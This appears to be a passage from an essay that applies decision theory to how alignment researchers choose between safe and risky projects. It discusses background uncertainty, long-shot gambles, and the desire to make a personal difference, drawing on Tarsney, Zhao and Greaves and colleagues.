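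The theorem can't rank our three running examples, because their means are equal. If we make each gamble's prize 10% larger, the gambles become a 1 in 10 chance of 0.011 and a 1 in 500 chance of 0.55. If uncertainty about the field's progress follows a logistic distribution, the improved moderate gamble dominates the safe project once the standard deviation reaches about 0.09. I doubt anyone can forecast the field's progress that accurately, so this requirement looks easy to meet.

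The improved large gamble needs a standard deviation of about 5.1, or five times everything the field is expected to deliver, which isn't believable. If the moderate gamble's prize were only 1% larger, the required standard deviation would be about 0.83, but such a small advantage in the mean is also harder to establish.

Most projects probably meet the requirement that the gamble be bounded. Independence is a stronger assumption, and it fails for followers and hedges because their results depend on how well the rest of the field does.

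The left tail is also a problem, because the basic theorem requires that the field's progress can take every value, and progress can't be negative. The safe project guarantees total progress of at least 0.001, while the moderate gamble can leave the world with none. A person who cares enough about the worst case could therefore choose the safe project without violating dominance.

The version with a floor avoids this problem if all levels of progress below some point lead to the same failure. That seems plausible for alignment. If the field has learned almost nothing by the time the world needs a solution, an extra thousandth of a unit of progress probably won't make the failure any less bad.

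### Tiny chances of vast payoffs

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) applied background uncertainty to ethics. People who care about the total value in the universe don't know how much it contains apart from the effects of their own choices. If this background value is independent of those choices, adds to what they achieve, and has tails at least as thick as exponential ones, the option with the higher mean becomes dominant once the uncertainty is wide enough.

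Tarsney argued that the tails are this thick. Cosmologists know of no upper limit on the size of the universe, so we can't rule out enormous numbers of beings whose lives are good or bad. Being unsure which probability distribution is right also thickens the tails, because the candidate with the thickest tails accounts for most of the probability of extreme outcomes.

The result is weaker for long shots. In one of Tarsney's examples, we are 95% sure that the background value lies within a range worth 1,000 lives. An action has a 50% chance of killing one person and a probability p of saving two. It has a positive mean if p is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing if p is above about 25.2%. If success would save 2,000 people instead, the action has a positive mean if p is above 0.025%, but it dominates doing nothing only if p is above about 0.30%, twelve times as high.

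If the alternative is saving one life for certain, a person may reasonably refuse a long shot whose chance of success is below roughly 1 divided by the width of the background uncertainty, measured in lives. This is true even if a huge prize makes the long shot's mean vastly higher. Tarsney thinks the width is at least a billion, which puts the limit at about one in a billion or lower.

Alignment projects appear to be well above this limit. On the pessimist's curve, the safe project raises the chance of a good outcome by 69 millionths. The limit affects only the choice between alignment and a surer way of doing good. Two alignment projects offer small chances of the same good outcome, so if the future can only be good or bad, the project with the higher chance dominates even without background uncertainty.

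### Wanting to make a difference oneself

Suppose someone can either save one life for certain or take an even chance of saving two lives or none. If they care about how many people survive worldwide, they should be almost indifferent, even if they dislike risk, because one life hardly changes the total. But if they care about the difference they personally make, and dislike risk in that, they will prefer to save one life for certain, because the gamble has a 50% chance of saving no one.

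This person's curve starts at zero contribution and doesn't include the rest of the field's progress. Suppose they value a contribution d at √d. The safe project is worth √0.001, or about 0.032, and the moderate gamble is worth 0.1 × √0.01, or 0.010. They would exchange the gamble for a guaranteed contribution of 0.0001, a tenth of its mean. If all contributions were ten or a thousand times smaller, they would still accept a tenth of the mean.

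A project that is small compared with the field therefore needn't be small to the person doing it. Its value to them would still be roughly linear in progress if the project were small compared with what they consider a worthwhile achievement, and if their value curve were smooth near zero. But most people probably judge their achievements by what one person can do, which is roughly the size of the project itself. Background uncertainty doesn't restore linearity either, because this person deliberately leaves it out.

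Risk aversion matters less over a long career of independent decisions. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, imagines an official who can either save 400 of 1,000 infected people for certain or take an even chance of saving all or none. Many people would choose the certain option if they faced this choice once. But over 100 independent decisions like this, always taking the gamble has only a 2.8% chance of saving fewer people than always choosing the certain option.

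Zhao uses a theorem about long series of independent gambles with positive means, where no single gamble's stakes outweigh all the others. As the series grows, its total mean grows faster than its spread, so anyone who isn't extraordinarily risk-averse eventually prefers taking the whole series to taking none of it. Zhao argues that we should make each choice by the policy we prefer for the whole series, whether that series is one person's decisions over a lifetime or the decisions of everyone who faces such choices.

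For the person with the square-root curve, a single moderate gamble is worth 90% less than a single safe project, but thirty independent moderate gambles are worth only about 10% less than thirty safe projects. Thirty large gambles are still worth about 94% less, because most likely none of them will succeed.

The effect of risk aversion also depends on which difference the researcher wants to make. The safe project is certain to add progress, but if the threshold is log-uniform, its chance of deciding whether the field succeeds is tiny and almost exactly the same as the moderate gamble's. A researcher who wants to have saved the world therefore faces nearly the same risk of disappointment with either project. Their risk aversion is a reason to leave alignment for something like malaria prevention, not to choose safer alignment work.

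### When many people want to make a difference

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that aversion to risk in one's own difference conflicts with benevolence, the desire for the world to be better. In a slightly simplified version of one example, a coin toss determines how good the world will be under three options:

| Option | World if heads | World if tails | Own difference if heads | Own difference if tails |
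|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 21 | 0 | 21 |

Option A gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20, and option B gives it an even chance of 10 or 21, so B dominates A and is better for the world. But A is certain to make a difference of 10, while B might make none, so the person with the square-root curve chooses A.

The damage can be worse when several people think this way. Greaves and colleagues imagine two people, Rio and Renzo, who each choose between a safe and a risky way to save lives. The safe way saves two people but does a small amount of harm. The risky way saves four people or nobody, and if both take it, exactly one of them will succeed. If the harm is small enough, each prefers the safe way because it guarantees that they personally save somebody. Together they save four people and do the harm twice, when they would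 certainly have saved four people without any harm if both had taken the risk.

This could happen in alignment research too. Suppose ten researchers could each test a different explanation of some failure in AI systems, and exactly one explanation is right. Whoever tests it adds 0.011 to progress. If all ten do safe projects instead, they add 0.010 in total. Testing all ten explanations is certain to produce 10% more progress than the safe projects, but each researcher has a 90% chance of finding nothing. If they all have the square-root curve, they will all choose the safe projects.

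People who care only about the world can also end up with a worse result than necessary, for instance if they misjudge what others will do. But if they are risk-neutral and agree about values and probabilities, nobody has a reason to depart from the best combination of choices once they have settled on it. Rio and Renzo do have a reason, even if they know everything about each other's plans. Greaves and colleagues admit that someone could resist this argument by denying that benevolence has to work well in groups.

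They find a similar problem for people who avoid unknown odds. This matters because researchers rarely know an untested idea's chance of success. Suppose two people bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn, one on red and the other on black. They can use an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls, where a win saves ten lives, or an urn with unknown proportions, where a win saves slightly more. If both bet on the same draw, exactly one of them wins, so they are certain to save more lives by using the unknown urn. But each may prefer the known urn because it tells them their own chance of winning.

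A person might defend such preferences as part of wanting a meaningful life. Greaves and colleagues think this desire often drives the preferences, and they don't claim that every motive has to be benevolent. But many people expect to find meaning by doing good. If their caution makes the world worse, it is hard to see how it gives their lives more of that kind of meaning.

The ten researchers could solve their problem by caring about what they achieve as a group, since testing all ten explanations is no risk to the group. But Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should include only those ten people. If it includes everyone, its members again care about how the world turns out.
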